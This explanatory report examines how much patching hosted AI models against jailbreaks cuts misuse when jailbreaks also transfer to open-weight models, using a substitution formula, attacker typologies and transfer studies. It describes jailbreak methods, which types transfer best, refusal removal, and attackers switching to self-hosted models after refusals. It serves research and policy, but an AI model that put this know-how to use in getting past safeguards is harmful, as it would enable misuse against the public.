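# How much patching hosted AI models reduces misuse when jailbreaks also work on open-weight models

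## Jailbreaks, patches and the share of risk a patch can remove

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do something its developer built safeguards to prevent. Most of these models are large language models, which write text and computer code in reply to a request (the "prompt") and can increasingly carry out tasks by operating other software. Developers train them to decline certain requests, such as for help making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. This training makes refusal likely but doesn't guarantee it, and people keep finding ways to word or frame these requests so that the model answers.

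A universal jailbreak is a single method that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. It worries safety researchers far more than a jailbreak that yields little more than one improper answer, because someone planning a serious crime usually needs answers to many questions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing safeguards at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies applies the term to methods that help a user complete a harmful process needing many exchanges with the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it more strictly, as a procedure that a machine or an untrained person can apply to any question to get an answer as good as an unrestricted model would give.

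A company's options for dealing with a jailbreak depend on where the model runs. Users reach a hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, only through the company's servers. The company keeps the weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) private, so it can change the model, screen inputs and outputs, and monitor how customers use it. An open-weight model, such as those in the Llama and Qwen families, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once someone else has a copy on their own computer, the developer cannot control how it is changed or used.

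When a company learns of a jailbreak in its hosted model, it normally patches the model, and the fix reaches every customer at once. But jailbreaks often transfer, meaning that one made for a particular model also works unchanged on another, sometimes from a different developer. A patch can therefore block a jailbreak completely on the hosted model and still prevent little misuse, because attackers can use the same jailbreak on another model.

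### What a vendor can change after release

A patch here means any change a vendor makes to a model or its filters after release to block a known jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides a developer's defences by purpose. System safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep people who would misuse the model from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the defences effective as new jailbreaks appear.

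Clymer and colleagues describe a full set of safeguards for a hypothetical company, choosing measures they expect leading developers to use. A customer first passes an identity check, which makes it harder to open a new account after a ban. Each request then goes through a safety classifier, a separate AI system that blocks harmful-looking requests. If the request passes, the model may still refuse because of its training. If the model answers, a second classifier reads the request and answer together and can block the answer before the customer sees it. The system logs every block. A customer who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the customer to the authorities.

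The same hypothetical company also pays a bounty to people who report jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a lone amateur might pay. It adds each new jailbreak to the training data for both the model and the classifiers, and updates them every 24 hours. This is patching in the narrow sense, and it depends on the rest of the system because the company learns of new jailbreaks through its logs and the bounty.

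Few of these measures survive when a developer publishes the weights.

| Measure | What the vendor can do on a hosted model | What remains on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Retrain against a new jailbreak and serve the new version to everyone | The training in the copy as released, which a user can remove |
| Safety classifiers | Tighten or retrain them at any time | Only the filters that the user chooses to run |
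| Account monitoring, bans, reports to police | Spot patterns of abuse and cut off the customer | Nothing, since there is no account and no log |
| Identity checks and access rules | Keep risky functions for vetted customers | Nothing on the copy itself, though download sites can run checks of their own |
| Jailbreak bounty | Fix what people report | Better future releases, with no effect on existing copies |
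| Rollback or withdrawal | Restore an older version or shut the model down | Nothing, since existing copies keep working |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that a developer can ship filters with an open-weight model, but anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. The paper contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) similarly notes that a provider can restrict or retire a closed model it finds too dangerous, but nobody can do that to weights that are already public.

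Some protection remains after a model's weights are released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, describes safety training as the one mitigation that continues to apply after release, as long as it survives any further training by users. Tse and colleagues also note that add-on filters deter unsophisticated users and prevent accidents, even though they are easy to disable. People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company still face any checks that company runs. Tse and colleagues count these hosts, along with the platforms that distribute weights, as the main remaining points of control. An improved version from the original developer helps only where people choose to install it, which attackers will not do.

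### Three shares that are easy to confuse

If a vendor retests a known jailbreak after patching and 99 of 100 attempts fail, the block rate is 99%. Companies and outside testers can measure this rate fairly easily. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reports in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that robustness to widely accessible jailbreaks differs substantially between providers and between subject areas, so no single figure describes hosted models in general.

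The share of attempts that are blocked can differ enormously from the share of attackers who are stopped, and the second figure is the one that bears on harm. Someone who has a 1% chance of success on each try and can make 100 independent tries will get through at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, however, and account bans exist partly to stop people from making 100 of them.

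A different quantity is the share of harm through the hosted model that the patch prevents. The vendor's logs are a poor guide to this share, because misuse disappears from them whether a blocked attacker gives up or finishes the job on another model. Switching models after a block is called substitution, and any count of prevented harm has to subtract the harm it moves to other models.

The broadest measure, and the one that matters for public policy, is the share of all jailbreak-enabled harm that the patch prevents. Some attackers never used the hosted model, so no patch to it affects them.

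A simple formula connects these quantities. It is this report's own illustration, not a published model, and it uses four inputs:

- q is the chance that the patch holds against a given attacker, over the whole of that attacker's effort.
- s is the chance that an attacker whom the patch stops will move to an open-weight model.
- r is the harm that the attacker achieves there, as a fraction of what the hosted model would have made possible.
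- h is the hosted share of all jailbreak-enabled harm, where the total includes harm done with open-weight models after refusal removal (changing a model's weights so that it no longer declines harmful requests).

Take the harm that attackers would have done through the hosted model without the patch, and call it 1. The patch fails in a fraction 1 − q of it, and that harm stays. In the remaining fraction q the patch holds, but a share s of the attackers move and achieve r times the original harm, so q·s·r comes back. What is left is 1 − q + q·s·r, and the share removed is therefore

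share of hosted harm removed = q(1 − s·r)

share of all jailbreak-enabled harm removed = h·q(1 − s·r)

Two cases with invented inputs show how much the harm a patch removes depends on what blocked attackers do next. In both, the patch blocks 99% of the harm on hosted models (q = 0.99), and a vendor would report that figure. In the first case, most blocked attackers move to open-weight models (s = 0.8), which serve them almost as well (r = 0.9). Out of 100 units of harm, 1 gets past the patch and about 71 reappear on open-weight models, so the patch removes about 28%. In the second case, half of the blocked attackers move (s = 0.5), and the open-weight model is a poor replacement for their purpose (r = 0.2). About 10 units reappear, so the patch removes about 89%. If hosted models account for half of all jailbreak-enabled harm (h = 0.5), the patch removes about 14% of the total in the first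 case and about 45% in the second.

Improving a patch removes little additional harm when attackers can easily switch to an open-weight model. With s = 0.8 and r = 0.9, raising q from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the number of attackers who get through by a factor of ten, but raises the share of hosted harm removed only from about 25% to about 28%. With s = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the same improvement raises that share by 8 percentage points.

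In this formula, r can exceed 1 if a private copy of an open-weight model is good enough for the job, because no company is monitoring its use. An attacker who moves to one from a hosted model no longer risks a ban or a police report and can work for as long as the hardware allows. Cybersecurity Dive reported from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that threat groups were turning to open-weight models to get around the guardrails on leading hosted ones. At the same event, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, suggested that attackers running a complex operation would rather not do it where someone might be looking. A patch can still reduce harm when r exceeds 1, since some blocked attackers give up. With s = 0.5 and r = 1.5, it removes about a quarter of hosted harm. The patch increases harm only when s·r exceeds 1. At s = 0.8 and r = 1.5, total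 harm from the people who had been using the hosted model rises by about a fifth.

The formula does not account for the possibility that a blocked attacker moves to another hosted model instead of an open-weight one. If only one of several vendors patches, h must be reduced to that vendor's share. The formula also omits people whom the safeguards deter from ever trying. It ignores timing, so a patch that delays an attack by three months counts as no reduction in risk.

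The uplift model that Clymer and colleagues built is probably the most fully developed attempt to turn safeguard tests into an estimate of risk. Uplift is how much further an AI assistant takes an attacker than the attacker's other tools would. The uplift model treats safeguards as a delay. Experts first estimate how an amateur's chance of success grows with the days invested, using an assistant without safeguards. A red team (people paid to attack the system) then measures how long it takes to get a given number of harmful requests past the defences, and the uplift model adds that time to the amateur's schedule. If an amateur needs 100 answers and could collect them in 10 days from an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes another 20 days, then the amateur has the same chance of success on day 30 as they would have had on day 10 without safeguards. Some amateurs will have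 given up by then, and the uplift model calculates how many from the experts' estimate of how long people persist.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the level the developer had declared acceptable, so a company that promises to respond within one month would have ample time. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A month would also be far too slow for an attack that needs only a few days of help from the model.

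That calculation barely accounts for substitution. The authors assume that amateurs facing safeguards make the same requests in the same order and only spend longer on them. Other AI models can enter only through the baseline against which the authors measure added risk, which here is a world without the assistant in question. This is a reasonable way to judge one company's product, but it means that a hosted assistant can have a low risk estimate even if people who left it for something else do a great deal of harm.

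### Four kinds of attacker

The values of s and r depend on whom the patch has blocked, so a vendor cannot set them by writing a better patch. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor who might use a capable open-weight model. Ordinary users do not modify weights, and rely on existing software for running models, published jailbreaks and other ready-made bypass tools. Skilled developers have the computing power of a single machine and use public tools to edit models and fine-tune them (train them a little further on new examples). Professional teams can retrain a model thoroughly and build agents around it, which are systems in which the model plans and carries out tasks with other software. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

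A block on a hosted model seems to be a real obstacle for ordinary users. The best field evidence comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* draws on 97,895 AI-related discussion threads from cybercrime forums, dated November 2022 to December 2025, several thousand of which the researchers read closely. From late 2024 on, forum users complained that jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots had become hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Discussion then shifted to well-established jailbreaks for offline open models, which no vendor can update. But users found these models slower, much weaker and demanding of hardware. In the formula, s is clearly above zero for this group and r is well below 1. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails do add friction for newcomers, which they call perhaps counter-intuitive in a paper otherwise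 critical of the industry. In a later sample running to July 2026, forum users were still looking for jailbreaks, and the methods had grown more elaborate as vendors blocked the simpler ones.

The study deliberately excludes organised crime groups and states, and acknowledges that the people who use these tools most effectively may have the least reason to post about it. Forum users also reported that DeepSeek's models had lighter guardrails than American ones, so some of the movement may be towards looser services, not only private copies.

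Skilled developers can remove a downloaded model's refusals, so a block on a hosted model deprives them only of some convenience and any extra ability the hosted model has. That difference in ability depends on the task. According to a Lawfare commentary on AI-assisted hacking, attackers cannot yet simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, but such models do help experts carry out attacks and find software flaws faster. So r may be close to 1 for an expert who wants help with one step, and close to zero for a novice who wants the same model to do the whole job.

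Well-resourced actors can routinely switch to open-weight models when a hosted model refuses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help in October 2025 with planning a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports described an influence effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on its own machines. The campaign probably did little harm. The YouTube videos that OpenAI traced to it had single-digit view counts, and its most-viewed meme on one art-sharing site had 108 views. It is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT's help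 would have made the campaign more effective, so r is hard to estimate even in a case this well documented.

The size of the best open-weight models strengthens the vendor's case for patching. Running and adapting the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from those models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. An ordinary user who leaves a hosted service usually moves to a model much smaller than the top-ranked open-weight one, and r for that user should reflect the smaller model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

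Tse and colleagues argue, however, that the interaction between the four types matters more than any one of them, since a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it for ordinary users to download. Something like this already happens on a small scale. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums for uses of "uncensored" models, and found skilled members sharing instructions for running such models privately, as an alternative to the criminal chatbots on sale there. One had posted a script for a complete self-hosted application. Each such contribution raises s and r for people who could not have done the work themselves, without changing the hosted vendor's block rate.

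Because s and r tend to be high in the same people, using their averages overstates how much harm a patch removes. In an invented example with q = 0.99, half of the harm through a hosted model comes from ordinary users with s = 0.2 and r = 0.3, and half from a well-resourced group with s = 0.9 and r = 0.9. The patch removes about 93% of the harm from the ordinary users and 19% of the harm from the well-resourced group, or 56% overall. Putting the average values, s = 0.55 and r = 0.6, into the formula would give 66%. The overall figure weights each group by its share of the harm, so if nearly all jailbreak users are amateurs but a handful of capable groups do most of the damage, the result will be close to the figure for the capable groups.

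*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses the same idea mathematically for a related question, whether a developer should publish a model's weights at all. It assumes that the time each group takes to obtain an adequate substitute for a restricted model is exponentially distributed, so a group with rate λ has a substitute by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Sophisticated adversaries start with a rate of 0.95 a year, which gives them an average wait of about 1.05 years and a 61% chance of having a substitute within one year. Opportunists may have a rate close to zero, in which case restriction denies them nearly all of the model's benefit. These rates are assumptions, not estimates from data. A single value of s doesn't capture how the chance of substitution grows over time, so a patch may look very effective after a month and much less so after two years.

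Commey also says that sophisticated users strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and gain as much as they would from a model without any, while the safeguards deter some opportunists. By the same reasoning, a patch to a hosted model could be worth having even if it did nothing to stop the most capable attackers. Its value would depend on how much harm opportunists do.

### What researchers have and have not measured

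Nobody appears to have directly measured what share of all jailbreak-enabled harm disappears when vendors patch their hosted models. Testers measure q, or at least block rates from which one might infer it, but the other inputs depend on events that vendors can't see.

Vendors keep detailed records, but only of activity on their own services. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This is a valuable sample of what attackers do on a hosted model, but estimating s requires knowing what the account holders did in the weeks after the ban. OpenAI learned what happened to the campaign against Takaichi only because the operator came back and asked for help with the paperwork. Nobody keeps a central record of open-weight model use. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking how people use these models, and with what effect,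 among the main obstacles to managing their risks.

Two sources suggest that hosted models account for a considerable share of AI-assisted cybercrime, but neither gives a fraction to use for h. Google researchers quoted by MSSP Alert found that people on underground forums still rely on legitimate AI services for malicious work, probably because those services are everywhere and have a better reputation than the illicit alternatives. The Lawfare commentary describes a single hacker who used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. However, much of this activity may not belong in the calculation. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users turned to language models mainly for get-rich-quick schemes, low-level fraud and passive-income projects. When they used the models for coding, it was mostly for generic programming, which a model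 will do without any jailbreak. A patch does not prevent that use, so harm from it should not count in h.

Some of the missing quantities look measurable in principle. Commey's list for a developer considering release includes, for each relevant group, how long it would take to get an adequate substitute and how much capability the release would add. It also includes the number of users whom public access would newly enable and a separate measurement of how far default safeguards deter misuse. The time to get a substitute is close to what an estimate of s needs. Hughes and colleagues propose a simpler indicator, which is to track the prices forum sellers already charge for output from jailbroken or poorly guarded models (one was asking a dollar a picture for fake nude images in 2023). These prices would be a rough gauge of whether guardrails work. If a price rose after a round of patches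 and stayed up, that would suggest customers had not found an equally good substitute for free.

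## Why jailbreaks transfer between model families, and how often

The value of a patch depends partly on how often jailbreaks transfer. To measure this, researchers make a jailbreak on one model (the source) and run it unchanged on another (the target). The transfer rates they report range from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from the type of jailbreak and how well the target resists attack, and some comes from how testers count successes.

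### The 2023 result and attempts to repeat it

The best-known evidence of transfer comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote a program, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), that searches for a suffix, a short string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. These suffixes usually read as gibberish. GCG needs a model's weights to run, so the researchers used it on two sizes of Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, and then tried the suffixes on hosted models. Suffixes made to work on both Vicunas succeeded 87.9% of the time on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM-2, 53.6% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

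Later work confirmed only part of this. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reproduced the GPT-3.5 result but found little transfer to GPT-4 and no reliable transfer to models such as Llama 2 and Gemma, which were trained on people's preferences between answers. Suffixes did not transfer even between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The paper concludes that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that work across many models, though it leaves open that such suffixes exist.

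By 2026, GCG suffixes seem to have stopped transferring between most model families. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) generated suffixes using a small Qwen model and tested them on seven other models. They succeeded about 25–36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for the more general kind of suffix. These tests concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks that users type themselves.

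The 2023 finding therefore still shows that jailbreaks can transfer from open to hosted models, but its percentages come from models that are long out of date and a method that other jailbreaks have overtaken.

### Shared representations

Transfer between different companies' models is surprising because each company does its own safety training. Angell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* that it happens because different models come to represent language in similar ways. A shallower possible explanation is that the companies happen to make similar mistakes in safety training.

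The study covered 33 types of jailbreak and 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model can serve as the source for each of the other 19, which gives 380 pairs. Analyzing each pair required knowing how strong each jailbreak was on the source and how similar the two models were.

A separate model, the judge, scored how much real help each answer gave with the harmful request. A jailbreak prompt's strength was its average score over ten answers. Repetition mattered because, although most prompts got the same score every time, the scores for nearly one in five covered the whole range from total failure to total success.

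To measure similarity, the researchers gave both models the same harmless prompts and compared their representations, the long lists of numbers into which a model converts text. Two models are similar if they organise the prompts in similar ways, even if the individual numbers differ. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match, and scores above 0.5 were rare. Because the prompts were harmless, the comparison is little evidence of how either model learned to refuse. If transfer came only from shared mistakes in safety training, we would have no obvious reason to expect similarity on harmless text to predict it.

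Transfer AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. It is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target had a higher strength score on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every prompt that worked had a higher score than every prompt that failed. A high AUROC can occur with a low transfer rate. If only 5 prompts in 100 transfer, but they are the 5 strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1 and the transfer rate is 5%.

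A jailbreak was more likely to work on the target model when it was stronger on the source model and when the two models' representations were more alike. Prompts that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than prompts that hide the request in a cipher. The paper's explanation is that role-play in ordinary language draws on representations that most models share, while a cipher depends on quirks of a particular model.

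These are correlations, so Angell and colleagues also ran an experiment to test the cause. They used distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). They trained the student on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts and never sent the teacher a harmful request. To keep this training from weakening the student's safeguards, they also included 5,120 harmful requests paired with refusals the student itself had written.

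Similarity rose quickly in all three teacher–student pairs. The largest gain came from distilling a Gemma 2 model into a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which raised the score from 0.28 to 0.42. Transfer from student to teacher also rose, both for the standard set of jailbreaks and for new ones made on the student. Distilling one Llama model into a smaller one barely changed their similarity, probably because models in the same family already have much in common.

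The experiment plausibly explains part of the 2023 result. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so it was a partial imitation of GPT-3.5 when Zou and colleagues used it to attack GPT-3.5.

The study covered only three pairs and one round of training, all with open-weight models, which is a narrow basis for a general theory. Similarity also cannot fully explain transfer, because the most robust hosted models are clearly less exposed than others with similar representations. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that similar representations make transfer more likely but a target's own defences can still prevent it.

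### What a jailbreak changes inside a model

Two further studies looked at what happens inside a model when a jailbreak works. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) asked whether different types of jailbreak exploit the same weakness. They extracted a "jailbreak vector", a direction in which one type of jailbreak pushes the model, from the model's internal activity on that type. Steering the model away from that direction often blocked other types of jailbreak, even when their wording had nothing in common with the original type.

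A 2024 version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* reports an attack success rate of zero for most combinations of steering vector and jailbreak type. The main exception was a jailbreak type that makes the model follow odd style rules. It still worked under steering with most of the other vectors, in one case 55% of the time.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. They compared different jailbreaks within a model rather than the same jailbreak across models, but their finding fits the account that Angell and colleagues give. If several model families represent harmfulness in similar ways, wording that weakens this signal in one will tend to weaken it in the others. Vendors might therefore be able to block jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet by aiming a patch at the common mechanism.

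Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied GCG suffixes in more detail. They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four open-weight models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Their analysis relies on a model's refusal direction, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The further the activity lies along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse.

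The best overall predictor of transfer was how far a suffix pushed the model's activity away from the refusal direction. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one predicted very little. For suffixes made on a Llama 3.2 model and tried on a Qwen2.5 model, a push one standard deviation larger than average multiplied the odds of success by nearly four. So few suffixes made on the Qwen model worked on the Llama model that the researchers could not estimate any effect in that direction. They describe the Llama model as the better aligned of the two, so suffixes transferred more readily from the harder target to the easier one.

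There is some evidence that the push causes success rather than merely accompanying it. Changing the search to favour suffixes with a larger push raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from a very low 1.4% to 2.1%.

### Why text transfers and images mostly do not

Some models accept pictures as well as text, and an attacker can alter a picture so that the model complies with a harmful request. Two studies in 2024 found that these image jailbreaks, unlike text ones, did not seem to transfer between vision-language models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to where an attack enters the model. Attacks on the input can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only if the two models arrange those representations in much the same way.

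They prove this for a simple case, two networks that give identical outputs but use different internal coordinates. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and reads off an output with a set of weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every x. An attacker who alters x therefore changes both outputs by the same amount.

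If the attacker instead adds a disturbance δ to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ, but the second's changes by w · (Qδ), which can be entirely different. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the disturbance pushes the second network's output the wrong way for the attacker half the time. The change in the second output, as a fraction of the change in the first, averages zero and has a typical size of about √(2/(πH)), which is 1.2% for H = 4,096, the size of the representations in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

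Real models do not differ by random rotations, so Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in practice. They trained ten image classifiers, identical except for their random starting points. Attacks on the raw pictures worked almost as well on new classifiers as on the ones they were made for, while attacks on the internal layers mostly failed on the new ones. For language models, they used "soft prompts", strings of numbers that enter the model directly in place of words. These jailbroke the model they were made for, with varying success, but almost always failed on others. Normally, only someone running a model on their own hardware could use a soft prompt, because hosted services accept text and files, not raw internal values.

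The last experiment used 16 vision-language models. Text suffixes were made on two models at a time and tried, without any pictures, on the other 14. The success rate of a single attack on the new models ranged from 0% to 100%. It tended to be higher when the target and source were built on the same language model, while the image-processing component made little difference.

On this account, an image acts more like a disturbance to the model's internal representation than like ordinary input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the same paper, says this is because text enters as discrete units that models share, while each model uses its own component to convert images into internal values. Image jailbreaks did transfer in the paper's tests when the two models' internal representations were similar enough. This suggests that a vendor's patch prevents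 a larger share of the harm from an image jailbreak than from a text jailbreak, because a blocked attacker is less likely to find another model on which the same image works.

### How far the rates vary

*SoK* (systematization of knowledge), a systematic review with new experiments by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), has the broadest comparison of attacks. They used 13 published methods to make jailbreak prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B), then ran the prompts on three open-weight targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). The average transfer rate was 43.4% for the best method and 3.7% for the worst, and the unweighted mean of all 13 was about 22%.

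The paper also reports a transfer ratio, the success rate on the target model divided by the success rate on the source model. A ratio of 1 means the prompts work equally well on both. The table shows the success rates of seven of the 13 methods when aimed directly at one open-weight model and one hosted model.

| Method | Rough idea | Average transfer rate | Average transfer ratio | Direct success on DeepSeek-V3 | Direct success on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
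|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Automated search guided by output probabilities | 43.4% | 0.46 | 99% | 5% |
| PAP | Persuasion | 35.8% | 0.90 | 63.5% | 15% |
| ReNeLLM | Disguise as a different task | 32.3% | 0.43 | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| ActorBreaker | Gradual steering over a conversation | 30.6% | 0.62 | 69.5% | 35.5% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a second model | 28.4% | 1.34 | 54% | 14% |
| GPTFuzzer | Variations on ready-made templates | 7.8% | 0.31 | 88.5% | 1% |
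| CipherChat | Encoded requests | 3.7% | 0.14 | 40% | 42.5% |

LLM-Adaptive's average transfer rate of 43% is high because all three transfer targets were open-weight, so it doesn't measure the chance that a jailbreak transfers between any two models. When Xu and colleagues used the method to attack ten models directly, it succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of them. On the other four, all hosted, it succeeded 5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen2.5-Max.

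Xu and colleagues measure this unevenness with a concentration index borrowed from economics. They square each model's share of an attack's total success and add up the squares. With ten models, the index is 0.10 for an attack that works equally well on all of them and 1 for an attack that works on only one. LLM-Adaptive scores 0.16, about the same as an attack that works equally well on six models and fails on the other four. ActorBreaker scores 0.11, so its success is spread almost evenly. Attackers are most likely to respond to a patch by using the same attack on another model when the attack's success is evenly spread.

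The cipher method, by contrast, worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 42.5% of the time, one of the higher rates against that model, but hardly transferred. This agrees with Angell and colleagues' findings on ciphers. Small models may also be too weak to decode the request, which would protect them without any safeguard.

*JailBound* (November 2026) tested prompts made on Qwen2.5-14B against many other models. Average success ranged from 35.5% to 60.6% on Qwen targets, with the highest rate on Qwen3.5-9B, and from 24.0% to 50.2% on Llama targets, with the lowest on the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Because these ranges overlap so much, attacking a model from the same family as the source gave only a modest advantage. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had the lowest rates, and Gemini models fell between those and the Qwen and Llama models.

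Low average rates for hosted models can hide much higher rates for particular attacks. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested prompts made on Qwen3-8B with seven methods against two hosted models. GCG, which has a poor record elsewhere too, succeeded 2.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's new method reached 64.0% and 71.3%, and the best earlier method reached about 50% on both. The researchers had an interest in making their own attack look strong, and their benchmark dates from 2023, but success rates still differed by a factor of about thirty between attacks that used the same source and target models.

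These percentages also have different denominators. Xu and colleagues count every prompt a method produced, including those that failed on the source, which is how PAIR can have a transfer ratio above 1. The Qwen3-8B experiment reused only prompts that had succeeded on the source. The second approach gives higher figures for the same behaviour, so 43% in one study and 64% in another are not directly comparable.

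### Sources of error in transfer tests

Many of the target models are small or old. The three in the comparison by Xu and colleagues have 3 billion to 27 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues used nothing newer than Llama 3.3, from 2024. Tests on small models are a fair guide for ordinary users, who mostly move to such models, but a much weaker guide to what a well-resourced group would find on the largest open-weight models.

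Testing a model on its own also leaves out the safety classifiers around a hosted product. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examined 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and notes that most of them do not defeat current production classifiers. Transfer rates from open to hosted models therefore probably overstate what an attacker would achieve against the full product, at least on the subjects its classifiers cover. Transfer rates from hosted to open models do not have this problem, because an attacker with a private copy can leave the classifiers out.

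Grading is another source of error. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often count an answer as a success because the model did not refuse, even when the answer contains nothing harmful. This inflates transfer rates, perhaps most for small models, which are more likely to give useless answers. Some tests also define success loosely. For example, one measure Zou and colleagues used counts a request as successful if any of several suffixes works on it.

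Transfer tests leave out adaptation, which biases them in the other direction. They use a fixed prompt, but a real attacker whose prompt fails on a new model can change it or run the method again on that model. Results from Xu and colleagues give a rough idea of the difference. ReNeLLM succeeded 66.6% of the time on average when aimed directly at a model and 32.3% when its prompts came from another model. For ActorBreaker, the figures were 61.4% and 30.6%. The direct and transfer tests had different sets of targets, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that transfer rates understate how useful a known method remains after a patch to someone willing to do some work.

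### From hosted to open, and from open to hosted

Patching a hosted model is less effective when its jailbreaks transfer to open-weight models, because blocked attackers can use the same jailbreak there. The most detailed evidence that jailbreaks transfer well in this direction comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a competition with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with instructions hidden in emails, web pages and code, and 8,648 succeeded. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model in the competition and two more.

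Attacks transferred easily from robust models to vulnerable ones and rarely the other way. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break. The rerun included 44 attacks that had broken it, and their success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to get past strong safety training, and that many models share such weaknesses.

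These results call for caution because there were only forty-four attacks, all of them prompt injections, and participants could adapt what had worked on one model for use on the next, which would exaggerate transfer. But the pattern agrees with the one-way transfer that Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found between Llama and Qwen, and with an earlier competition reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In that competition, attacks discovered on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred better than most, and Llama 3.3 70B was among the easiest targets.

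Not all hosted models are robust, however. In the 2026 competition, attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest rate for any model, compared with 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. A jailbreak that defeats only a weak hosted model may not work on many others, but one that defeats a very robust hosted model will probably also work on many open-weight models. Vendors will be in the greatest hurry to patch jailbreaks of the most robust models.

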